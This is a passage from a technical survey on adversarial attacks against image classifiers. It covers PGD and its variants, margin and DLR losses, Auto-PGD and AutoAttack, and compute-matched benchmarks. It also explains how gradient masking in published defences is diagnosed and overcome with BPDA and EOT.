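The same three researchers introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It starts from x⁰ = x and repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = clip(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))),

where "clip" enforces both the budget and the pixel range. They set α to one brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. A budget of 8 levels therefore gets 10 steps, only two more than a channel needs to reach the edge. They chose this number to limit the computing cost.

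A targeted version uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the sign step instead of adding it, which moves the image towards that class. With the least likely class as the target and a budget of 8 levels, the iterative attack reduced the standard Inception network's accuracy to 1.8%, while a single step towards the same target reduced it to 27.2%.

The untargeted iterative attack left the model with 26.4% accuracy. Oddly, it missed the perturbations that brought accuracy down to 1.8%, even though they would also have counted as successes for it. Taking more steps is therefore not enough to make an attack strong, because the loss it maximizes also matters, as the next section explains.

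Mądry and colleagues used the same update but ran it several times, each time from a random point in S. "PGD" now usually means this version.

### An example where one step fails

Consider an image with two channels, and measure δ in units of ε so that each entry lies between −1 and 1. The margin m is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so the label is correct while m is positive. Suppose that

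m = 1.2 − δ₁ + 0.2δ₂ − δ₁δ₂.

The attack tries to lower m. The rates of change of m are −1 − δ₂ for the first channel and 0.2 − δ₁ for the second. At the original image these are −1 and 0.2, so the attack should raise δ₁ and lower δ₂. FGSM goes straight to (1, −1). By the linear estimate, m should fall by 1.2, to zero. But the last term, −δ₁δ₂, adds 1 at that corner, so m is 1.0 and the label is still correct.

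PGD starts at the same point and takes steps of 0.5.

| Steps taken | δ | m | Rates of change of m | Next direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 1.2 | (−1, 0.2) | up, down |
| 1 | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.85 | (−0.5, −0.3) | up, up |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.2 | (−1, −0.8) | up, up |
| 3 | (1, 0.5) | −0.2 | (−1.5, −0.8) | up, up |

After the first step, the rate of change of m for the second channel is negative instead of positive. Lowering δ₂ reduces m only while δ₁ is below 0.2, and the first step took δ₁ past that value. PGD recomputes the gradient and starts raising δ₂ instead. The third step would lead to (1.5, 0.5), but projection moves the point back to (1, 0.5), where the label becomes wrong. A fourth step would reach (1, 1), where m is −0.6, its lowest value in the square.

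One step fails here because the product term makes the two channels interact.

### Random starts and the full procedure

PGD can also get stuck. If it starts at (−0.9, −0.8) in the same example, the first step leads to (−0.4, −1), where m is 1.0. Along that edge, the first channel has no effect on m, and the budget prevents the attack from lowering the second any further. PGD stays there, although the square contains perturbations that change the label. With steps of 0.5, about 11% of uniformly random starting points end on that edge. Three independent starts would all fail only about 0.14% of the time.

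Starting from the original image happens to work in this example, but it is a poor choice for testing trained defences. *From adversarial examples to training robust models* warns that training against PGD from a fixed start can produce a network whose loss is shallow at the training images but steep nearby. An attack that starts at the image then gets a misleading gradient, while a random start usually avoids the shallow spot.

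The whole ℓ∞ attack is short:

```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, steps T, restarts R

repeat R times:
    δ ← random values, each uniform between −ε and ε
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to the image
        δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(g), −ε, ε)
        δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x
    if the network misclassifies x + δ:
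        return x + δ
return "no adversarial example found"
```

FGSM is the special case with no random start, R = 1, T = 1 and α = ε. For an ℓ2 budget, the attack starts at a random point in the ℓ2 ball, takes steps of α·g/‖g‖₂, and clips the pixels before shrinking δ. Several restarts count as one attack, so an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails.

Over T steps of size α, a channel can move at most Tα. The allowed range is 2ε wide, and a channel that starts near the wrong end may have to cross nearly all of it. When Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε set to 8 levels, they took 7 steps of 2 levels, for a total of 14, slightly less than the full 16. Their 20-step test allows 40 levels of movement, which leaves room for a channel to reverse direction on the way.

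*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε and three random restarts on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. The loss levelled off before the last step, but the network had only two convolutional layers. Liang and colleagues recorded the step at which a PGD variant found its highest loss on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. That step varied widely from image to image, and for some images even limits of 500 and 1,000 steps seemed too low. A step limit that is high enough for one network may therefore be too low for another.

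A flat loss curve doesn't show that a model is robust. Durgule found that adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy had similar average loss curves. The number of steps before the first error distinguished the networks better.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues set the attack inside a larger problem, which they wrote as

min over θ of E[max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

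where E is the average over images and their labels. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, and the researchers trace them back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is adversarial training, which a later section covers. Because the maximum is inside, the attacker moves second and can adapt δ to whatever parameters the designer has chosen.

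This formulation replaces a list of known attacks with a single quantity, the worst loss in S. If that quantity is small enough for an image, S contains no adversarial example. For cross-entropy, the worst loss must be below ln 2, or about 0.69. When a network misclassifies an image, some wrong label is at least as probable as the correct one, so the correct label has probability at most 1/2 and the loss is at least ln 2.

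An attack can raise the loss a great deal without causing an error. With ten classes, the correct label can have the highest probability at just above 0.1, which gives a loss of almost 2.3. A different perturbation may cause an error at a lower loss.

The guarantee also depends on the true maximum loss, but PGD gives only the loss at the best point it found. How useful the guarantee is in practice depends on how close that loss is to the maximum.

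### Whether PGD is a universal first-order attack

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much PGD's result depends on where it starts. They used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, with both standard and adversarially trained networks. For each image, they started PGD from 10⁵ random points in the ℓ∞ ball and ran it until the loss stopped rising. The final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers.

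The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball would be, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90°. Along a straight line between two final points, the loss dipped in the middle. The ball therefore contained many separate loss maxima with similar values.

The researchers conjectured from this that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary, meaning that no attack using only gradients of the loss with respect to the input will find much higher maxima of the loss. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every attack of this kind. They compared this to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with limited computing time can break it, even if an attacker with unlimited time could.

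The restarts are good evidence that PGD's result depends little on the random starting point, at least for those images and networks. They are much weaker evidence that no higher maximum exists. If a share p of starting points leads to a better maximum, then N random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. With N = 10⁵, at least one start would probably have found it if p were above about 0.00003. In high dimensions, p can easily be smaller than that. Suppose PGD reaches the better maximum only when 20 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 channel values each start in a particular half of their range. Such starting points make up 2⁻²⁰ of the ball, or about one in a million, and 10⁵ restarts would miss them all about 91% of the time. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, and argue only that first-order methods would have trouble finding them.

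All 10⁵ runs climbed the same loss with the same kind of step, so repeating them also cannot expose a fault that affects every run. If a particular network's gradients are misleading throughout the ball, the runs may all end at similar values far below the maximum loss in the ball. Ten images are also a small sample for generalising to networks trained in other ways.

Liang and colleagues make a related criticism, that PGD returns an answer with no measure of its quality. They propose a general-purpose solver that checks whether its result satisfies the constraints and is close to a stationary point, where no small allowed move would increase the loss to first order. This check can reveal that a search stopped too soon, but it can't rule out a higher maximum elsewhere, since every local maximum also passes.

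### What the attacks did to trained networks

The clearest evidence for using many steps comes from the accuracy figures reported by Mądry and colleagues. They trained the same wide CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version at a budget of 8/255 with full access to its parameters.

| Training images | Unperturbed | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
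| Perturbed by FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Perturbed by PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network misclassified every image attacked with seven steps of PGD, yet it was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on unperturbed ones. Testing with FGSM alone would therefore have suggested that FGSM training had solved the problem. Kurakin and colleagues had also seen higher accuracy on attacked images with ImageNet, and named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a simple, predictable change, and a network trained on such changes can learn to infer the label from them. The effect disappeared when they used an iterative attack or one that did not depend on the true label.

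The attacks differ less on the PGD-trained network, but its accuracy is still about 10 percentage points higher under FGSM than under 20 steps of PGD. Starting FGSM from a small random perturbation weakened the attack on this network, leaving 60.3% accuracy, but strengthened it against the standard network. A random start is useful mainly when enough steps follow it.

On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of unperturbed images correctly and 95.6% under FGSM. More steps and more restarts both lowered its accuracy:

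| Steps | 1 start | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The strongest setting needs up to 2,000 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Part of the gain from 100 steps may come from letting each channel move farther. The researchers give a step size of 0.01 for the 40-step attack, so a channel can move at most 0.4 from its starting value, while the allowed range is up to 0.6 wide.

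The gain from restarts qualifies the universality claim. With 40 steps, going from one start to 20 raised the error rate from 6.8% to 9.6%, so some runs succeed on images where others fail. Final losses can be close together and still fall on both sides of the point where the label changes, and robust accuracy depends on whether the best run on each image changes the label.

Attacks with other objectives gave the conjecture mixed support. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps with a loss from Carlini and Wagner left 46.8% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for 20 steps of PGD. On MNIST, a targeted attack with 40 steps and one start left 92.7%, compared with 93.2% for untargeted PGD with the same settings. The differences are small, as the conjecture predicts, but the targeted result shows that untargeted PGD was not the strongest gradient attack even in the original tests. Later attacks reduced accuracy further.

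These figures are all for white-box attacks, and an attack that is stronger with full access to a network is not always stronger when transferred to another. Kurakin and colleagues found on ImageNet that multi-step perturbations transferred somewhat less well than single-step ones. Mądry and colleagues found the opposite for standard CIFAR-10 networks. When they computed perturbations on one copy of a small network and tested them on an independently trained copy, accuracy was 32.9% under FGSM and 6.6% under seven-step PGD. The two studies used different datasets, networks and attack settings, so neither result settles which attack a black-box test should use, and running both is safer.

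## Losses, step sizes and ensembles that strengthen the attack

PGD can miss adversarial examples because it maximises an unsuitable loss or uses the wrong step size. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many overestimates of robustness to these two settings. They replaced both and added two other kinds of attack to make AutoAttack, which has become the standard test for robust image classifiers.

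### How cross-entropy saturates

The last layer of a classifier gives each class i a score zᵢ, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If y is the correct class, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

∇ₓL = −(1 − p_y)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

When the network is confident and correct, every coefficient in this formula is close to zero. Suppose the correct logit exceeds the second-largest logit by 40 and the others are much lower. Then 1 − p_y and the probability of the second class are both about e⁻⁴⁰, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In exact arithmetic this would not hurt an ℓ∞ attack, because the sign step ignores the size of the gradient. But 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so once the gap between the two logits reaches about 17, the computer stores p_y as exactly 1 and the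 first term disappears.

The second term stays nonzero for longer, because 32-bit arithmetic can store e⁻⁴⁰ as long as it isn't added to a much larger number. The attack then still raises the rival's logit, but the part of the gradient that would lower the correct one is zero. At a lead of roughly 100, the rival's probability also rounds to zero, and the attack has no gradient. This can happen at a smaller lead, because backpropagation multiplies these tiny numbers by others.

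Croce and Hein demonstrated the problem on a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The gradient was zero for almost every pixel channel, and the attack achieved little. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which cannot change any prediction, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. On the full test set, an improved version of PGD that still used cross-entropy left 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.3% on unperturbed images. Other attacks reduced accuracy to about 40%.

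### Losses based on the margin

The Carlini–Wagner margin loss skips the softmax and uses the logits directly:

L_CW = max over i ≠ y of zᵢ − z_y.

This loss is the margin m from the worked example of PGD with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the predicted label is wrong. Its gradient is ∇ₓz_k − ∇ₓz_y, where k is the highest-scoring wrong class. The coefficients of the two terms are always 1 and −1, however confident the network is.

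The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits. A designer could in principle multiply them by an extremely small constant and make the gradient vanish again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the margin by another difference between logits:

L_DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves this loss unchanged. With logits of 40, 0 and −10 and the first class correct, L_DLR is −40/50 = −0.8. Dividing the logits by 10 gives −4/5, again −0.8, while cross-entropy rises from about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 0.025.

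Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, attacks with the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks with the DLR loss, and never more than 5 points lower. For networks trained for ℓ2 robustness, the choice of loss made little difference.

Rescaling the logits can also make cross-entropy a more effective attack loss. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) multiply the logits by t/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest, so that the rescaled gap is always t. They treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. An earlier version of the method set t to 1 by trial and error, but Yu and colleagues choose t to minimise a bound on the relative rounding error. With only two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + eᵗ), which gives t ≈ 1.28, close to the earlier value. They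 report stronger attacks than with ordinary cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use the loss p_k − p_y, the probability of the leading wrong class minus that of the correct class. They show that its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one that lowers the correct class's probability and one that raises the wrong class's. Both parts still shrink towards zero as p_y approaches 1, so this loss doesn't remove the saturation problem. Xie and colleagues tested it on adversarially trained networks, and its advantage there may not carry over to a network with extreme logits.

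### Trying several target classes

An untargeted margin attack pushes toward whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but the perturbation budget may be too small to reach that class. Suppose the correct class leads class A by 2 and class B by 3, and the budget allows an attack to reduce the gap to A by at most 1.5 and the gap to B by at most 3.5. An attack that keeps pushing toward A fails, although one that pushed toward B could succeed.

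The remedy is to run the attack once for each of several target classes t and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Croce and Hein use a targeted form of DLR for this:

L = −(z_y − z_t)/(z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The denominator has to change because t may be the class with the third-largest logit. The original denominator would then equal the numerator, and the loss would stay at −1.

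The targeted attack used the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image as targets. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only nine of 999 on ImageNet. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack left lower accuracy than the untargeted one, with the largest difference being 35.9% versus 48.4%. The comparison somewhat favours targeting, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted attack had five restarts. On MNIST, the untargeted attack usually did better.

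### Momentum and Auto-PGD

With a large step, PGD crosses the allowed set quickly but can jump back and forth over a maximum, while with a small step it can settle on a maximum but may not get far from its starting point. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step usually stopped improving after a few iterations, so an attack with many steps isn't necessarily strong.

Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress slows. Each iteration first computes the ordinary PGD point z, then adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous movement:

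xᵗ⁺¹ = P(xᵗ + 0.75(z − xᵗ) + 0.25(xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹)),

where P is projection onto the allowed set. If the gradient keeps the same sign in some channel, the movement builds up to the full step. If the sign flips every time, the movement settles at 60% of the step, which dampens the oscillation.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size at a checkpoint if either of these conditions holds:

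- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss
- the step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found has not improved since then

After each halving of the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far. With a budget of 8 levels, the step size starts at 16 levels and could fall to 1 level after step 70. The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the run, so a longer run spends more steps exploring before it narrows the search. The user chooses only the number of steps.

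Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD, which used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Of the 43 ℓ∞ networks, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with misleading gradients, where a constant step of 2ε worked best.

The loss seems to matter more than the step rule. The strongest fixed-step version left an average accuracy of 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin loss. Auto-PGD lowered these averages to 54.0% and 49.5%, and reached 48.5% with DLR.

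### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all of them fail. The first runs Auto-PGD with cross-entropy for 100 steps. The second runs Auto-PGD with targeted DLR for 100 steps on each of nine target classes.

The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It approximates the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the image towards it and repeats, again for nine targets. FAB uses the gradients of the logits, not of the cross-entropy, so it still works when the softmax saturates. The fourth attack, Square, uses no gradients, so it can find errors when they are useless. It makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error, with up to 5,000 queries to the network.

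Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 deterministic networks from published defence papers. The table gives accuracy under attack for six of them, including both networks from Mądry and colleagues. The other four are CIFAR-10 defences from Atzmon and colleagues, Pang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang.

| Network | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
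|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry, MNIST | 89.6% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| Atzmon | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Pang | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% | 69.6% | 29.7% | 29.1% | 66.8% | 26.9% |

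On Pang's network, cross-entropy failed on nearly nine images in ten, while DLR and FAB fooled the network on every image. On Xiao's network, FAB found no errors, and Square did far better than any gradient attack. The combined figure there is lower than Square's alone because different attacks succeeded on different images. Targeted DLR was the most reliable of the four attacks, never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any network. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square and 89 for cross-entropy.

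AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in 48 of the 49 cases. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from a published 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, AutoAttack found robust accuracy 0.03 points higher than a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps had found.

The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, falling from 47.04% to 44.04%. It was apparently a different trained copy from the one that had 45.8% accuracy in their original experiments, since its accuracy on unperturbed images was slightly different. Their MNIST network fell from 89.62% to 88.50%, almost entirely because Square found errors that both versions of Auto-PGD missed. This is evidence that gradient searches can overlook adversarial examples even on a well-known adversarially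 trained network.

AutoAttack has a separate version for networks with random components, which averages 20 gradients at each point before taking a step. Croce and Hein ran nine tests with it on six networks, three of them at two budgets. They left out FAB because it returns points very close to the class boundary, where a small random variation can restore the correct label. Accuracy fell below the published figure in every test, and by more than 10 points in seven of them. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, used this version on a network whose internal state starts at random, and reported 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. They caution that results from the randomised version are not directly comparable with those from the standard one.

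Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences. Some defences defeat it without being robust.

### Searching for the smallest perturbation

A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, whereas PGD works within a fixed budget ε. If the attack finds an error at distance d, the image counts as misclassified at every budget of d or more. One run over a test set therefore gives a curve of accuracy against ε, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each value.

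DeepFool, one of the earliest attacks of this kind, treats the network as linear around the current image. If the margin between the correct class and another class is m, the nearest point where the linear approximation reaches zero is at

δ = −m∇ₓm/‖∇ₓm‖₂²,

a distance of m/‖∇ₓm‖₂ away. With a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 4, the step has length 0.25. DeepFool moves towards whichever class has the nearest boundary, recomputes the gradient and continues until the label changes. It is fast, but it stops soon after it crosses a boundary and makes no further effort to shorten the perturbation.

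The Carlini–Wagner attack puts the distance and the error into one objective. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) gives the targeted form as

min over δ of ‖δ‖ₚ + c·f(x + δ), with f = max(max over i ≠ t of zᵢ − z_t, −κ).

The function f falls as the target class t's score rises relative to those of the other classes, and stops falling once t leads by κ. With a positive κ, the attack therefore aims for a confident error, while with κ = 0 a point on the decision boundary is enough. The attack has to search over c, running the whole optimisation several times, because too small a value keeps the perturbation short but does not change the label, and too large a value changes it with a longer perturbation than necessary.

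Fixed-budget attacks can also measure the minimum distance if an outer search adjusts ε. The extra runs take time, but the inner attack can use the whole budget, which is often easier than following the decision boundary closely.

### Comparisons at equal compute

New attacks often look better than old ones because they had more computing time. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) limited each attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. An outer search over perturbation size turned the fixed-budget attacks into minimum-distance ones so that both kinds could be scored the same way.

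The score measures how far an attack lowers the curve of accuracy against ε. For each image, the researchers took the smallest successful perturbation that any attack had found, which gives a reference curve that falls to zero at some budget ε₀. If ρ is the accuracy on unperturbed images, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀ and A* is the area under the reference curve, the score is

(ρε₀ − A)/(ρε₀ − A*).

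An attack that always matches the smallest known perturbation scores 100%, and one that finds no errors up to ε₀ scores zero.

On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, the targeted and untargeted versions of Auto-PGD scored 97.6% and 97.5%. The basic iterative method, which is PGD without random starts, came third with 94.6%, and PGD came fourth. The tested versions of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner were among the worst, with 46.8% and 62.5%. Single-step FGSM scored 62.9%.

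DeepFool scored poorly partly because it stopped early, using only about 260 of its 2,000 passes. The limit hurt Carlini–Wagner's result because most implementations default to 10,000 steps in each of several runs. It might rank higher with much more time. The two best attacks under the ℓ2 norm had almost the same score, and one of them, DDN, is a minimum-distance attack.

Scores also depended on the implementation. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation and about 26% in the ART library. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the search reached small budgets. On ImageNet with the ℓ∞ norm, the original implementation scored 39.1% and the AdvLib version scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy and AdvLib used DLR, which probably explains at least part of the difference.

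Two 2025 papers report attacks that beat PGD. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* compared attacks on three image datasets with different amounts of computation. Its method, Spiking-PGD, outperformed ordinary PGD, by the most when computation was scarce. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* tested an attack that needs no projection. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each step moves the image part of the way towards x + ε·sign(g). Both ends of that path are within the limit, so every point between them is too. This attack lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three types of model and both datasets.

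The amount of computation an attack needs matters more on large test sets. For an image that survives every attack, AutoAttack takes 1,900 gradient steps and then makes 5,000 queries. A single 100-step run takes about a nineteenth as many gradient steps. Xie and colleagues used their probability margin to build a stronger single attack. Its first stage raises the leading wrong class or lowers the correct one, and its second stage does both together. They report that it beat earlier single attacks on 29 of the most robust public networks. They then evaluated ImageNet models on a million images and found that the results differed substantially from those on the usual ImageNet test set. Testing more images can therefore reveal problems that would not show up in a small set, even if the attack is weaker.

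A single attack can succeed almost as often as an ensemble, but a small gap in success rate may still mean a large relative difference in the number of images that resist attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) compared attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a network had classified correctly. The full ℓ1 version of AutoAttack, an ensemble, succeeded on 98.5% of them, and Auto-PGD alone succeeded on 96.2%. Auto-PGD therefore failed on 38 images, more than twice as many as the 15 on which the ensemble failed.

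### When plain PGD is enough

Plain PGD is enough to show that a network is not robust if it finds an adversarial example, because the example is valid whatever method found it. Against a network with standard training, a few steps are usually enough, and an attack that uses more computation would add little.

A claim that a network is robust needs a stronger test than PGD with cross-entropy loss. In Croce and Hein's results for the 15 most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR loss came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack ensemble on every network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 0.7 to 4.1 points too high on 13 of them, and 8.7 and 13.6 points too high on the other two. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step size would usually do slightly worse than Auto-PGD.

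An error of a few points may be acceptable when tracking one network during development or comparing similarly trained networks. But a tester cannot tell from a cross-entropy attack whether its error is 1 point or 14. A reasonable compromise is to use PGD for routine tests, check a sample of images with targeted DLR, and run the full ensemble before publishing a robustness figure.

### Attacks through a surrogate model

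Any of these attacks can also be run on a substitute model, or surrogate, and transferred to the target. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) tested whether standard or adversarial training produces better surrogates. They adversarially trained 36 image-classification architectures and obtained standard versions of each. The main comparison used four smaller architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, all in both standard and adversarially trained versions. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image, under a perturbation budget of 16/255.

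Adversarially trained surrogates produced stronger attacks than standard surrogates on both kinds of target, but the difference was much larger on adversarially trained targets. Average accuracy on those targets was 13.2% with adversarially trained surrogates and 48.1% with standard ones. On standard targets, the figures were 26.6% and 32.9%, respectively.

The first result agrees with the CIFAR-10 transfer tests by Mądry and colleagues. The advantage against standard targets is less expected and much smaller. The perturbation budget was four times the usual one for ImageNet, so the size of the effect may differ for less visible perturbations. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different networks to rely on similar features, so an attack on one network can exploit those features in another. They argue that publishing a robust model could make other models easier to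 attack.

Surrogates also help testers who have full access to the target. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) adds a module to existing classifiers. The module's output can jump after a tiny change in the image, which makes its gradients unreliable. Wang therefore computed perturbations on several surrogates, including the original classifier without the module, and tested the complete system on the perturbed images.

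## Checking that a failed attack means a robust model

An attack can fail because the model has no adversarial example within the budget, or because the search missed one. Both outcomes look the same in a robust accuracy figure. A common cause of missed examples is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to the attack. The saturated softmax described in the previous section is one form of it.

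### Causes of gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traced gradient masking in published defences to three causes. One is a step with no useful derivative, such as thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten thresholds, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slightly brighter pixel usually gives the same row, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

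Randomness has a similar effect. Some defences resize and pad the image by random amounts on each run. The gradient from one run is correct only for that run's random values, and the next run uses different ones.

Long computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend, for example, uses a generative model to clean an image in many steps before passing it to the classifier, and backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the steps. Over 100 steps, scaling the gradient by 0.9 each time multiplies it by about 0.00003, while scaling it by 1.1 each time multiplies it by almost 14,000.

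### Correcting the gradient

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps that have no useful derivative. The attack runs the real model on the forward pass, but on the backward pass it replaces the derivative of each such step with that of a similar, differentiable function. Many defences clean the image with a preprocessor g, whose output is close to its input, before passing it to a network f. The identity function can then replace g on the backward pass, so the attack approximates the gradient of f(g(x)) by the gradient of f at g(x).

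Suppose g rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16. Its true derivative is zero, so PGD doesn't move. With the stand-in, PGD might raise a channel from level 100 one level at a time. The classifier's input doesn't change at first, because values up to 103 still round to 96. But 105 rounds to 112, so a 5-level change in the image becomes a 16-level change in the classifier's input.

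The stand-in should be used only on the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues found that also using it on the forward pass made the attack much weaker or ineffective, because the perturbation was then optimized against a different model.

For random models, the attack averages the gradient over n runs before each step:

∇ₓE[L] ≈ (1/n) Σ ∇ₓLᵢ,

where Lᵢ is the loss in run i. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Its random error shrinks in proportion to √n. If the true gradient for a channel is 1 and the randomness adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10, a single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time. An average of 100 runs gives it 84% of the time.

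An attack on a randomised defence needs fresh random values at every step. The original evaluation of the resizing defence used an attack optimised for a small, fixed set of resizings, which left 32.8% accuracy. Its designers thought covering many more was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation (EOT) and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image in all ten runs.

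BPDA can also bypass a long computation. Alternatively, the attack can search over a variable that generates only images the cleaning step would leave unchanged.

### What happened to published defences

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for white-box robustness without proof. The table shows the accuracy that remained under attack at the perturbation budgets from the original papers.

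| Defence | Cause of masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No useful derivative | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | No useful derivative, randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | No useful derivative | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Randomness | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | ImageNet | 0% |
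| PixelDefend | Long computation | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Long computation | MNIST | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

The attacks defeated six of the seven defences that relied on masking and partly defeated the seventh, Defense-GAN. Only the claims for the two forms of adversarial training held up, and the claim for the cascade version was modest and made at about half the usual perturbation budget.

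Masking can undo the benefit of adversarial training. A defense that combined thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported robust accuracy of 80%, but BPDA reduced it to 30%. That is well below what adversarial training achieves alone, because the network had trained against an attack that could not find its worst errors.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen newer defences. By then nearly all papers proposing defences included an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for the particular defence, compared with about a third in 2018. Still, none of the thirteen defences was as robust as claimed, although several models kept some robustness.

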